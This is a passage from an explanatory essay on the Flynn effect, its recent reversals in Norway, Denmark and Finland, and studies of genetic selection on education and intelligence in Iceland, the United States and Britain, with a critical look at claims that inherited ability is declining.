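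Researchers disagree about whether the rise has slowed. *Flynn effect*, an encyclopedia entry, cites a 2014 analysis by Trahan and colleagues that found gains of 2.93 points a decade on the Stanford–Binet and Wechsler tests, with no sign of slowing. Pietschnig and Voracek found slower gains in recent decades on every kind of test. They also found a slowdown when they looked at the continents separately, so differences between countries may not explain the disagreement.

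### Flynn's puzzle

Taken literally, a rise of 29 points means that the average person of 1909 would score about 71 by the norms of 2013, close to the usual cut-off of about 70 for intellectual disability. On fluid tests, the average person of 1924 would score about 64. The encyclopedia entry cites a less extreme estimate by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who calculated that Americans in 1932 would average 80 by the standards of 1997, and that nearly a quarter of them would seem "deficient". But people of that time ran farms, railways and universities, so the low scores can't mean that half the population was unable to cope with ordinary life.

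The average IQ score of young Dutch men rose about 20 points in 30 years on a matrices test, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. If the whole bell curve had moved by 20 points, men above 145 on the old scale would have become about 35 times as common. Flynn pointed out in 1987 that nobody had noticed such an increase in genius in the Netherlands. He concluded that the tests measured something only weakly connected with intelligence.

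That calculation assumes that everyone gained equally, but several studies have found larger gains among low scorers. If the Dutch average rose by 20 points while the standard deviation shrank from 15 to 12, men above 145 would have become only about 14 times as common, though even that increase should have been easy to notice.

Some researchers see signs of rising ability outside the tests. Pietschnig and Voracek mention claims that top chess players are getting younger, scientists are publishing more papers, and inventors are filing more patents. None of this is strong evidence, because young chess players can now train with computers and far more people work in research than in 1900.

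In a 2007 book, Flynn argued instead that people in 1900 reasoned well about things they dealt with every day, but were less used to sorting the world into abstract categories or reasoning about hypothetical cases. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The test gives full marks for saying that both are mammals, which the child might have thought too obvious or too useless to mention.

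Flynn supported this with interviews that Luria, the psychologist who studied Shereshevskii's memory, conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told peasants that Germany had no camels and that a certain city was in Germany, then asked whether the city had camels. Some replied that they had never been there and couldn't say. They could reason, but they saw no point in drawing conclusions from a premise they couldn't check.

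The pattern of gains among American children fits this account. By Flynn's figures, between 1947 and 2002 they gained about 24 points on the part of the Wechsler test that asks how two things are alike, compared with about 4 on vocabulary and about 2 on arithmetic and general knowledge. A habit of thinking in categories would help most with the questions about how things are alike. Better reasoning of this kind is a real gain, since science and law depend on it. But it is narrower than a general rise of 29 points would be, and it doesn't imply that earlier generations had an intellectual disability.

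### Do the tests still measure the same thing?

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same ability in the same way in two generations. To check it, psychologists add one term to the simple model of a test score:

score on test *j* = τ*ⱼ* + λ*ⱼ*·*g* + *sⱼ*

Here τ*ⱼ* is the score of a person with average ability, and λ*ⱼ* is again the strength of the test's connection with the common factor. Invariance requires both to be the same for both generations. If they are, and average ability rises by Δ, the average score on test *j* rises by λ*ⱼ* × Δ, so the gains on different tests must be in proportion to their λ's.

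Suppose two tests have λ values of 0.8 and 0.4, and ability rises by half a standard deviation. Scores should rise by 0.4 standard deviations on the first test and 0.2 on the second. If they instead rise by 0.1 and 0.6, at least one test has become easier or harder for people of the same ability. This can happen when schools start to teach a certain kind of puzzle, or when a word in a vocabulary test goes out of use.

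*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) applied this check to five sets of results. Three were Dutch, from an adult intelligence test (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test (1982 to 1993). The other two were Estonian and Danish results that other researchers had already published. Invariance clearly failed, because some but not all of the subtests had become easier or harder for people of equal ability.

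Because of these failures, a rise in total scores doesn't reliably measure a rise in ability, though ability may still have changed. For example, outdated words in a vocabulary test would hide a gain in ability, while a widely taught puzzle would exaggerate one.

Researchers also disagree about whether *g* itself rose. Pietschnig and Voracek found smaller gains on tests more closely tied to *g*, and concluded that the gains were not in *g*. However, they ranked knowledge tests as the most closely tied to *g* and fluid tests as the least. Many psychologists regard matrices tests, which are fluid, as among the best measures of *g*. On that view, some of the tests most closely tied to *g* showed the biggest gains. Of the earlier studies that Pietschnig and Voracek cite, some found larger gains on tests more closely tied to *g*, some found smaller gains, and some found no relationship.

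*To g or Not to g?* used results from 1,187 American children who took three versions of the Wechsler test between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose, but the gains on the subtests were not strictly proportional to their correlation with *g*. When the researchers compared versions of the test, the children had gained more on the performance subtests, which involve tasks such as completing puzzles, than on the verbal ones. When they compared children by year of birth, the verbal gains were larger, but by a smaller margin. The method of comparison can therefore change which abilities seem to have risen most.

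The rise was probably not entirely in *g*, because the gains differ too much between tests. But the data are compatible with *g* having risen by a few points while particular skills rose much further.

### What caused the rise

Children spent far more years in school at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, so schooling is an obvious possible cause of the rise in scores. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains in countries with faster economic growth, which may reflect better schools. Adults also gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests, as one would expect if more schooling caused the gains. But infants' scores have risen too, and a study of knowledge tests still found large gains after allowing for education.

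They also doubt that schooling explains the large gains on fluid tests, because these tests require so little knowledge. This reason is weaker if Flynn is right, since pupils may learn to classify and to reason from hypothetical premises while studying other subjects.

Some evidence on the size of schooling's effect comes from *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations*, which used a survey of people over 50 in 22 countries, most of them European. An interviewer read out ten words, and participants repeated as many as they could. After adjustment for age, newcomers to the survey remembered about 0.029 more words each year between 2005 and 2022. Adjusting for education as well reduced this to 0.011, so education may account for roughly 60% of the gain. It may account for about 40% of the gain on a test in which people named as many animals as they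 could in a minute. These are upper estimates of schooling's own effect, because children who stayed longer at school often also had better food and richer parents.

Better nutrition and health would explain why infants gained and, because they mostly help children who lack them, why low scorers often gained more than high scorers. They could also explain why gains were slow during the war years and later slowed in rich countries. Better health could include less exposure to infectious disease and lead. American scores rose while blood lead levels fell, but the fastest gains worldwide came in the 1920s and 1930s, long before countries began to remove lead from petrol.

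The evidence on family size is contradictory. In theory, parents with fewer children can give each one more attention. A calculation for Iowa attributed a gain of 1.4 IQ points a decade to smaller families. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* cites a study of Norwegian conscripts in which the decline of large families explained part of the rise. But Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains after 1960 in countries with higher birth rates. Their finding casts doubt on the explanation but doesn't refute it, because national birth rates are a crude measure of how large the families of the people tested were.

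People may also have become better at taking tests. Suppose someone used to leave 16 questions blank on a test with eight possible answers per question. Guessing would add two correct answers on average. If the standard deviation of scores is eight questions, that is a gain of nearly 4 IQ points without any change in ability. Studies in Estonia and the German-speaking countries found that guessing contributed to gains, but substantial gains remained after researchers allowed for it. Scores were also rising before most people took fast multiple-choice tests, and guessing can't help with questions that offer no choices.

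Screens and gadgets explain less of the rise in scores than they might seem to. Children in rural Kenya gained about 25 points between 1984 and 1998, or 1.8 points a year, with little access to computers or television. Expert video-game players did no better than other people on a matrices test. One genetic explanation is that people increasingly had children with partners from outside their own community, but this could account for at most about 3 points in 50 years.

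No single cause fits the whole pattern, and several probably reinforced one another. Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed a "social multiplier", in which a small improvement in some people's abilities makes work and conversation more demanding for others, whose abilities then improve. Modest causes could therefore produce a large rise in scores. Pietschnig and Voracek found the idea consistent with their results, but knew of no direct evidence for it.

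### The declines in Norway, Denmark and Finland

The best evidence that scores have fallen comes from the Nordic countries, where the military tests large shares of young men for conscription. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* puts Norway's turning point in the mid-1990s. Danish scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s, especially among low scorers, and began to fall around the turn of the century. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell.

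Researchers have reported declines in other countries too. *What Causes the Anti-Flynn Effect?* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2018) reports 66 declines in 13 countries, involving about 302,000 people. Some date from the first half of the twentieth century. The researchers searched only for declines, so their count doesn't show how common declines are compared with gains.

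One explanation is that better food, health care and schools have done nearly all they can in rich countries. This would explain why scores stop rising but not why they fall. For scores to fall, something must get worse, or the tests must become harder for reasons unrelated to ability.

### What brothers show about the cause

Some researchers blamed genes for the decline, on the theory that less able parents were having more children. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) tested this theory by comparing brothers. If the theory is right, each new generation contains more children from low-scoring families, and the average falls. But full brothers get their genes from the same two parents, so the younger brother's genes are no worse on average than the older one's. A change in the mix of families therefore can't create a trend within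 families.

The researchers matched army test scores for most Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 with official records of their parents and siblings. To measure the trend between families, they first averaged the scores of first-born sons in each birth year. This average rose until the 1975 birth year and then fell.

They then looked for the same trend between brothers. Here they had to allow for birth order, because later-born children typically score a little lower. Suppose, as an invented example, that a second son scores 2 points below the first for this reason alone. If the environment is changing scores as well, the gap between the brothers will depend on how far apart they were born:

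| Trend within families | Second son, born 2 years later | Second son, born 6 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise by 0.2 points a year | 1.6 points lower | 0.8 points lower |
| No trend | 2 points lower | 2 points lower |
| Scores fall by 0.2 points a year | 2.4 points lower | 3.2 points lower |

If genes caused the whole national trend, brothers would fit the middle row in every period. If the environment caused it, brothers born before 1975 would fit the first row and those born after 1975 would fit the last row.

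*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) makes the comparison in two ways. The simpler one uses all the data and adjusts for birth order and each family's average. Scores within families rose until around 1975 and then fell, but the fall was much smaller than the one between families.

The second method used families whose first two children were boys, and adjusted for three more things. The first was regression to the mean. A boy with a top score has usually had some luck that his brother won't share, so the brother tends to score lower whatever the national trend. The second was change over time in the effect of birth order. The third was missing scores, because towards the end of the period more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. With all three adjustments, the trends within and between families matched.

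The exact match therefore depends on the adjustments, and if they are wrong, a change in the mix of families may explain part of the decline. But both methods show scores falling within families, which no change in the mix of families could cause. The same reasoning counts against immigration as the main cause, because immigration also changes which families are in the sample. The study is strong evidence that something in the environment lowered Norwegian scores, but it covers only 30 birth years, too few to reveal much about slower genetic change.

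Comparing brothers doesn't identify the environmental cause of the fall in scores. Any difference between the childhoods of an older and a younger brother could contribute, including changes in teaching, reading habits or willingness to try hard on an army test. The comparison also can't show that ability fell, because brothers grow up with different vocabularies and different tools for doing sums.

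### Which abilities fell

Norway's army test covers figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mainly from the matrices, and the later fall mainly from the words and the mathematics. The turning point matches Bratsberg and Rogeberg's, since men born in 1975 turned 18 in 1993. Nordmo and colleagues attributed neither the rise nor the fall to a change in general ability.

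This is a reasonable reading of the data, but three tests are too few to establish it firmly. They give three average changes, but a change in general ability plus a separate change in each test makes four unknowns, so any such analysis has to assume something about at least one of the tests. The uneven pattern is better supported than the conclusion about *g*.

The kinds of test on which scores fell suggest an explanation. The Nordic review cites researchers who attribute the decline to dated vocabulary in the test and young men's reliance on digital tools for arithmetic. Someone who has always had a calculator will be slower at mental arithmetic, but may reason just as well as his father did. Slower arithmetic is a loss, but a much smaller one than a fall in intelligence.

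Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) studied about 394,000 adults in the United States who took a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores on most of the abilities they measured stagnated or fell, while scores for rotating three-dimensional objects rose. The participants were volunteers, and the kind of person who volunteers may have changed over those years. But if the later volunteers had been less able or less careful overall, their scores for rotating objects should have fallen too.

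One study found that French adults tested in 2008 and 2009 did worse on a Wechsler test than the test's 1999 reference sample. Gonthier and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the results and found a significant fall only on the subtests that depend on cultural knowledge, where about a quarter of the questions had become harder for people of equal ability. Scores on the other subtests had stayed about the same. The results are therefore not good evidence that intelligence fell in France, but scores had not kept rising either.

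By contrast, *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reported that German secondary-school students' scores for reasoning about figures fell by about 5 points a decade. The samples included 19,474 students, and the tasks passed the check for measurement invariance. Because the tasks used figures, outdated words can't explain the fall. But the period includes the school closures of 2020 and 2021, so part of the fall may be temporary.

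### Are people becoming more specialised?

Psychologists at the University of Vienna have proposed that people's abilities are becoming more specialised. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, compare this to a decathlon. Good runners tend to be good jumpers, so results in the ten events correlate. An athlete who trains mostly for the javelin will at first raise their total score. Eventually the javelin gains shrink, results in the other events worsen from lack of training, and the total falls. If whole generations specialise, the correlations between mental tests should weaken, and total scores might rise for a time and then decline.

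Two studies of Austrian samples partly fit the idea. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) compared samples from 2005 and 2024, totaling 1,267 people, on six subtests that passed the check for invariance. Scores rose on all six, by about 3 to 19 points, while the share of variance explained by one common factor fell by 4 to 7 percentage points. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) also found gains on every part of a test between 2005 and 2018. The share explained by the common factor fell from 90.8% to 89.2%, a drop that could be due to chance.

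Weaker correlations alone don't lower anyone's score, because an average doesn't depend on how the tests correlate. The decathlon explanation requires some abilities to decline as others improve, and none declined in these two studies.

The correlations might also weaken without anyone specialising, simply because people become more alike in common ability. Low scorers gained most in the 2024 comparison, which narrowed the differences between people. Suppose common ability accounts for half of the variance on each of two tests, which makes their correlation 0.5. If the standard deviation of common ability shrinks by 10% and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to about 0.45.

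Later results give the idea little support. Oberleiter and colleagues studied 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers whom the military selected between 1992 and 2016. Most scores rose and one, for verbal analogies, fell, but the correlations showed no consistent change. The group was small and unusual, and its verbal arithmetic scores rose by 24 points a decade up to 2007, probably because of changes in who applied or how the military chose them. In the survey of people over 50, correlations became slightly stronger overall, but they weakened in some countries and strengthened in others.

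### Where scores are rising and falling now

Recent results differ by country, age group and ability:

| Place | People tested | Period | Rising | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Young men | After 1993 | – | Words and mathematics |
| Denmark | Young men | From about 2000 | – | Total score |
| Finland | Young men | After 1997 | – | Total score |
| United States | Online volunteers | 2006–2018 | Rotating objects | Several other abilities |
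| Germany | Secondary-school students | 2012–2022 | – | Reasoning about figures |
| Austria | General population | 2005–2024 | All six abilities tested | – |
| 22 countries, mostly European | People over 50 | 2005–2022 | Memory, naming animals and, slightly, arithmetic | – |

The gains among people over 50 are quite large, equivalent to 4.0 IQ points a decade for naming animals, 3.2 for recalling words immediately, 2.3 for recalling them later and 0.9 for simple arithmetic. Immediate recall rose by almost 10 points a decade in Spain and fell by 3.4 in Croatia. Some of the movement is noise caused by changes in the mix of countries surveyed in each round. Across the whole survey, the average number of words recalled immediately dropped from 5.39 in 2015 to 4.83 in 2017, then jumped to 5.51 in 2020, which is too fast to reflect real changes in people's memories.

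These gains are compatible with the Nordic declines because the two groups belong to different generations. People who joined the survey in 2005 were born in about 1941 on average, and those who joined in 2022 were born in about 1959. Norwegian scores began to fall with men born after 1975. The gains may therefore reflect the schooling and nutrition of the 1940s and 1950s, when today's pensioners were children. If the Nordic pattern holds elsewhere, gains among older people could continue for another decade or more and then stop.

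Gains on knowledge tests had nearly stopped internationally by the late 1980s, while reasoning with abstract figures kept improving for longer, though recent results for it conflict. Tests of words or cultural knowledge, which are the most likely to go out of date, account for much of the fall in Norway and France. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a conference summary of a new meta-analysis, covers more than 3,000 changes in scores between 1909 and 2025. Depending on the ability, the trend ranged from a loss of about 1 point a decade to a gain of 3. The researchers warn that the tests often failed the check for invariance, which is whether a test measures the same thing in different generations, and this limits what the trends can show.

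Young people's scores have probably stopped rising in much of northern Europe, and on some tests they have fallen. Trends elsewhere are less clear. Kenya's gain of 25 points suggests that poorer countries can still make large gains as schools and nutrition improve, but the Kenyan results end in 1998. Pietschnig and Voracek's list of 31 countries doesn't include India, Indonesia or Nigeria, which together have more than a fifth of the world's people. Nobody has measured whether the world average is rising or falling.

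## Whether inherited ability is changing

Test scores depend on people's genes and on the conditions they grow up in, so a population's average score can rise while its inherited ability falls. Inherited ability here means the average score a generation would get if every generation grew up in the same conditions. Nobody can measure it directly, because conditions keep changing.

Let a population's average score be 100 + G + E, where G is the change since some starting date that comes from genes, and E is the change that comes from everything else. Suppose G falls by 0.3 points a decade for a century. Better schools and food raise E by 3.3 points a decade for the first 50 years and then have no further effect:

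| | Start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| E | 0 | +16.5 | +16.5 |
| Average score | 100 | 115 | 113.5 |

A psychologist who had only the last row would see a strong Flynn effect followed by a slight reversal, but couldn't tell that the genetic trend had been the same throughout.

Some observed declines have been much faster than the one in this example. German students lost about 5 points a decade on reasoning about figures, and the comparison of Norwegian brothers suggests that Norway's decline had an environmental cause. But these faster changes could still be hiding a slow genetic change in either direction.

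### Larger heads or more mutations?

In *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), the astronomer Carl Sagan speculated that caesarean birth and in vitro fertilisation could let humans evolve larger heads and, with them, greater intelligence. Caesareans have removed much of the risk that a large head poses at birth.

Even without a penalty on large heads, average head size would increase only if people with larger heads left more descendants than other people, and Sagan's suggestion gives no reason to expect that they will. In vitro fertilisation helps even less, because the embryo still grows in a womb and the baby still has to be delivered.

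Even if selection favoured larger heads, cognitive ability would rise slowly. Suppose that in each generation the people who became parents had brains 0.01 standard deviations larger than average, and that children inherited half of this advantage. After 1,000 years, or 40 generations, brains would be 0.2 standard deviations larger. With a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, that would add about 1 IQ point, and only if size itself causes the whole correlation.

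The geneticist Gerald Crabtree expected a decline. He set out his argument in *Our Fragile Intellect* (2013), a two-part article in the journal *Trends in Genetics*. It has four steps:

1. Human intelligence depends on a very large number of genes, probably between 2,000 and 5,000. Crabtree extrapolated this from the genes on the X chromosome that researchers had already linked to intellectual disability.
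2. These genes work like links in a chain, so damage to any one of them can reduce ability.
3. New mutations appear in every generation. Over about 3,000 years, or 120 generations, everyone has probably inherited at least two that harm their intellect or emotional stability.
4. Selection for intelligence was intense among hunter-gatherers, who could die from one bad decision, and became weaker once people lived in large farming settlements. Harmful mutations have therefore accumulated.

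Crabtree wagered that an average citizen of Athens from 1000 BC would be among the brightest people in any modern company.

Two replies appeared in the same journal that year. In *Our robust intellect*, Kalinka, Kelava and Lewitus disputed the second step, arguing that the genetic systems behind the brain are more resistant to damage than a chain. In *Genetic entropy and the human intellect*, the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell accepted that mutations in many genes can lower intelligence, but argued that natural selection still removes them.

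Mitchell's objection matters because weaker selection doesn't lead to endless decline. If each person is born with *U* new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces a carrier's number of surviving children by a fraction *s*, the average number of harmful mutations per person settles at about *U*/*s*, where selection removes them as fast as they arrive.

Crabtree's two mutations in 120 generations imply a *U* of about 0.017. If *s* is 1%, people will carry about 1.7 such mutations on average. If easier living conditions halve *s*, the average will rise and level off at about 3.3, with less than half of that rise in the first 3,000 years. Mutations would keep accumulating at the full rate only if selection stopped altogether.

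*What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?* describes some evidence on the effect of each mutation. Ganna and colleagues studied 14,133 people in Sweden, Estonia and Finland, looking for very rare damaging mutations in genes that evolution has kept almost unchanged. Each mutation was associated with about three months less education, and with more than twice that in genes that are especially active in the brain.

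This supports Crabtree's claim that many different mutations can lower ability, but the effects are too small to support his conclusion. If the standard deviation of schooling is 3.5 years, six months is about a seventh of it, or roughly 2 IQ points. Two such mutations over 3,000 years would lower IQ by about 4 points. Crabtree's Athenian would then outscore about 60% of people today, which is above average but not exceptional.

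Crabtree also had no measurements of how strongly selection acted on intelligence in the past. Farming and city life may have rewarded planning, trade and record-keeping more than foraging did. Neither his argument nor Sagan's can establish whether inherited ability is rising or falling, so geneticists have looked for evidence in DNA.

### The decline in Iceland

If people with high polygenic scores have fewer children than other people, for whatever reason, the variants that raise the score become rarer in the next generation. Most methods can detect selection only if it has lasted for thousands of years. Very large genetic databases have recently made it possible to look for selection over decades, but the results are hard to interpret, according to *The challenge of detecting recent natural selection in human populations* (Mills and Mathieson, 2022).

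Iceland is a good place to study this because its genealogical records cover nearly everyone born there since 1910. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) used a genetic score that predicts how long people stay in education. Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, each extra standard deviation on the score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men.

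These figures give a rate of genetic change. Women in the sample had 2.84 children on average, and children get half of their variants from their mothers, so the mothers' contribution per generation was

½ × (−0.084 ÷ 2.84) = −0.015 standard deviations.

The mothers gave birth at an average age of 27.5, so this comes to −0.0054 standard deviations a decade. The fathers' contribution was another −0.0033. High scorers also tended to have children later, so their families had fewer generations per century. Accounting for this brought the total to −0.0104 standard deviations a decade.

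Kong and colleagues then checked the result by comparing the average scores of people born in different years. People with high scores live longer, so the oldest people still alive to give DNA had unusually high scores for their generation, which made the decline look steeper than it was. To avoid this bias, the researchers looked at people born from 1940 onwards, most of whom were still alive. Their average score fell by 0.0122 standard deviations a decade, which agrees with the first estimate within the margin of error. A genetic score for height showed no significant trend. The researchers settled on a decline of about 0.010 standard deviations a decade for education, and thought the true decline was more likely to be larger than smaller.

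The effect came almost entirely from very young parents. When the researchers left out children born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger, the score no longer correlated with the number of children. The selection could therefore weaken a great deal if fewer people had children that early.

To convert the decline into IQ points, Kong and colleagues used data from 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an intelligence test. A difference of one standard deviation in the score corresponded to 3.8 IQ points, so a decline of 0.010 standard deviations per decade corresponds to 0.038 IQ points per decade. At that rate, losing one point would take more than 250 years.

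But the score explained only 3.74% of the variance in schooling. The researchers assumed that all the relevant variants together would explain 30%, and that the unmeasured ones affect IQ and family size in the same way as the measured ones. On those assumptions, the decline is 0.038 × (30 ÷ 3.74), or about 0.30 points a decade. They tested part of this reasoning by repeating the fertility calculation with a weaker score, which explained 2.52% of the variance, and the rate of decline changed by the expected amount. But the test compared only scores that explained 2.52% and 3.74%, both far below 30%.

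Even the larger figure is only a tenth of the Flynn effect's 3 points a decade. Kari Stefansson, who helped lead the study, thought better schools could keep raising the general level of education despite the genetic decline, as he explained in Progress Educational Trust's *Education genes linked to lower fertility are declining*.

### The United States and Britain

*Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) had already found selection in the same direction among Americans. Beauchamp used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of about 20,000 people, and analysed participants of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. Both men and women with higher genetic scores for education had fewer children.

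Natural selection's effect on schooling was tiny. Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016), in *When genes and environment disagree*, put it at about one week per generation, while Why Evolution Is True's *Natural selection reduces years of schooling among Americans* (2016) gave Beauchamp's range as one to six weeks. According to the blog post, selection might weaken or even reverse in later generations.

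Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, went back to the same survey with newer scores and 8,827 white participants. They used the participants' numbers of siblings, children and grandchildren to follow selection through three generations, and found that its direction stayed broadly the same. They estimated that the genetic component of cognitive performance fell by 0.055 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.51, the expected fall in IQ is

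0.055 × √0.51 × 15 ≈ 0.6 points per generation.

Hugh-Jones and Edwards wrote that this could "only be considered a guess". The estimate depends on how much of the heritability the genetic score misses, and it assumes that the missing variants behave like the measured ones. Hugh-Jones and Edwards also noted that education, IQ and life expectancy had risen while the associated genetic scores fell, and concluded that environmental change had been much stronger than natural selection.

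In the largest study, *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated 33 genetic scores for 409,629 people in UK Biobank. Scores that correlated with more education, higher earnings and better health generally also correlated with having fewer children. Several scores rose or fell by about 0.05 standard deviations over 30 years of births, although emigration and changes in who volunteered could explain some of this.

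All of this work relies on research databases of volunteers, who tend to be healthier and better educated than average, so it can miss many of the people among whom selection is strongest. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui weighted their sample to resemble the wider population, the estimated effects grew by 48% on average.

| Country | People studied | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland (Kong and colleagues) | 129,808 people born 1910–1990 | Loss of 0.04 IQ points a decade as measured, or 0.30 by extrapolation |
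| United States (Beauchamp) | Survey participants of European ancestry born 1931–1953 | Loss of 1 to 6 weeks of schooling per generation |
| United States (Hugh-Jones and Edwards) | 8,827 white participants in the same survey | Loss of about 0.6 IQ points per generation, or 0.2 a decade |
| Britain (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui) | 409,629 people of European ancestry | Rise or fall of about 0.05 standard deviations in several scores over 30 years |

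The results from all three countries show change in the same direction, which is better established than the size of the change. The two American results come from the same survey, so they are not independent.

### Why selection could change direction

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain their results with an economic theory of fertility. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but it also means parents give up more income for each hour they spend looking after them. The second effect should dominate among people with low incomes and single parents, who have less money or time to spare. As the theory predicts, selection in Britain was much stronger in poorer households and among people without a partner. Among older parents, it was in the opposite direction.

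The American data fit the theory less well. Hugh-Jones and Edwards found stronger selection among low-income and unmarried parents, but no clear difference by education or by age at first birth.

Selection can also act in opposite directions in men and women. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that more education was associated with fewer children in one sex and more in the other, and lists similar results from Norway, Finland and elsewhere. Because children inherit half of their genetic variants from each parent, the two effects can partly cancel out.

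But the number of children educated people have is an unreliable guide to genetic change. Icelandic men with more schooling had slightly more children after accounting for their genetic scores, yet men with higher scores still had fewer. In a Wisconsin study that the Estonian paper cites, more educated men and women both had fewer children, but the genetic tendency towards education reduced the number only in men.

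All these estimates describe people who had their children in the twentieth century. The British participants were born before 1970, and family patterns have changed since then. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui concluded that it is probably too early to tell whether modern selection will have an important effect on population averages. Bostrom argues that a genetic decline would be too slow to matter before other developments overtook it.

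### What a score for education measures

Researchers often study education instead of intelligence because surveys routinely ask about it, while few include an intelligence test. But how long people stay at school depends on more than intelligence. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* reports a genetic correlation above 0.70 between education and cognitive ability. If the correlation is exactly 0.70, they share about half of their genetic variance (0.70² = 0.49). The rest of the genetic variance in schooling could reflect patience, ambition, health or a liking for classrooms.

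The Icelandic results suggest that some of these traits matter for family size. Among women who had only the compulsory ten years of schooling, those with higher scores still had fewer children, so time spent studying can't be the whole explanation. Kong and colleagues think the score partly captures a tendency to plan ahead and delay gratification. People with that tendency may be better at avoiding an early pregnancy, regardless of their intelligence.

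The estimated decline of 0.30 IQ points a decade looks too high. The extrapolation implies that one standard deviation in the full genetic tendency towards education corresponds to about 10.8 IQ points. With a heritability of 0.5, the genetic component of IQ has a standard deviation of only 10.6 points. The estimate therefore requires the genes for education and the genes for IQ to be practically the same. If they correlate at 0.70, the estimated decline falls to about 0.21 points a decade.

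Accounting for family background may further reduce the estimated decline in inherited ability, since polygenic scores lose about half of their predictive power when siblings are compared. Some of the variants becoming rarer may only be markers of a favourable home, and losing them won't make anyone less intelligent if they don't affect the brain.

Some of the family effect would still count. A variant might make parents more likely to read to their children, which would benefit even children who didn't inherit it. If that variant became rarer, fewer children would have such parents and average scores could fall. Nobody knows how much of the family effect comes from real influences like this one and how much is coincidence, so 0.2 points a decade is a rough estimate. The true figure could be lower for several reasons, or higher because of the volunteer problem.

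### Were the Victorians quicker?

Some researchers think inherited ability has fallen much faster than this. In *Were the Victorians cleverer than us?* (2013), Woodley, te Nijenhuis and Murphy used simple reaction time as evidence, which is how quickly someone responds to a signal such as a light. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton recorded averages below 190 milliseconds for young adults in the 1880s, while many modern laboratories report 250 or more.

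People with quicker reactions tend to do somewhat better on intelligence tests. Woodley and his colleagues combined 14 sets of reaction-time results from the 1880s to 2004, found that reactions had slowed, and used the correlation with test scores to convert the slowing into IQ points. They estimated that general intelligence had fallen by about 1.2 points a decade, or 14 points since Victorian times, and attributed this to less intelligent people having larger families. They argued that the Flynn effect had hidden the decline by raising narrower skills.

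Reaction time has an advantage over an IQ test because it doesn't depend on vocabulary or schooling, so the test can't go out of date as a list of words can. But the measurement depends heavily on the equipment. Galton used a mechanical pendulum device, whereas modern researchers mostly use computers. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second delays the signal by about 8 milliseconds on average, and the response button and software can add more.

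In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods and colleagues tested 1,469 people aged 18 to 65 with carefully calibrated equipment. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 once they subtracted the hardware delays. Reactions slowed by about half a millisecond for each year of age, so the young adults would have been faster than average. These results are much closer to Galton's figures than those from an ordinary computer test.

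The people tested also differed, since Galton tested visitors who chose to come to his laboratory in London, while many later researchers tested small groups of students. Dodonova and Dodonov argued in a 2013 reply that differences in apparatus, procedure and samples were large enough to produce the apparent slowing. Woodley and his colleagues answered in 2014 that the slowing remained after they corrected for several of these problems, but their corrections depend on details of the Victorian tests that nobody can now check.

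The conversion into IQ is doubtful even if people really have slowed down. Two traits can be correlated at one time without changing together over time. Taller people score slightly higher on intelligence tests, but nobody would use the increase in height since 1880 to estimate the change in intelligence.

The speed of the supposed decline also counts against a genetic cause. It is four times the highest Icelandic estimate and about six times the estimate that adjusts for the imperfect overlap between education and IQ. Selection may have been stronger in the nineteenth century than it was later, but there is no evidence in the genetic studies that it was ever strong enough to cause a 14-point decline in little more than a century.

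### Ancient DNA

DNA from old skeletons gives a much longer record. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied how genetic variants became more or less common in Europe and western Asia. They compared 15,836 people spanning 18,000 years with 6,438 modern people. The larger group included 10,016 ancient people with newly reported DNA data.

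A variant can become more common without selection if a group that carries it moves in. Akbari's team therefore tested whether steady selection across all times and places explained the changes in each variant better than population history alone. They found that selection had affected hundreds of variants in the past 10,000 years, whereas earlier work had found dozens.

Combinations of genetic variants that now predict complex traits had shifted by as much as one standard deviation. Stewart-Williams reports in *Recent human evolution in Europe*, a newsletter article about the study, that variants now associated with intelligence became more common, while those associated with body fat and schizophrenia became rarer.

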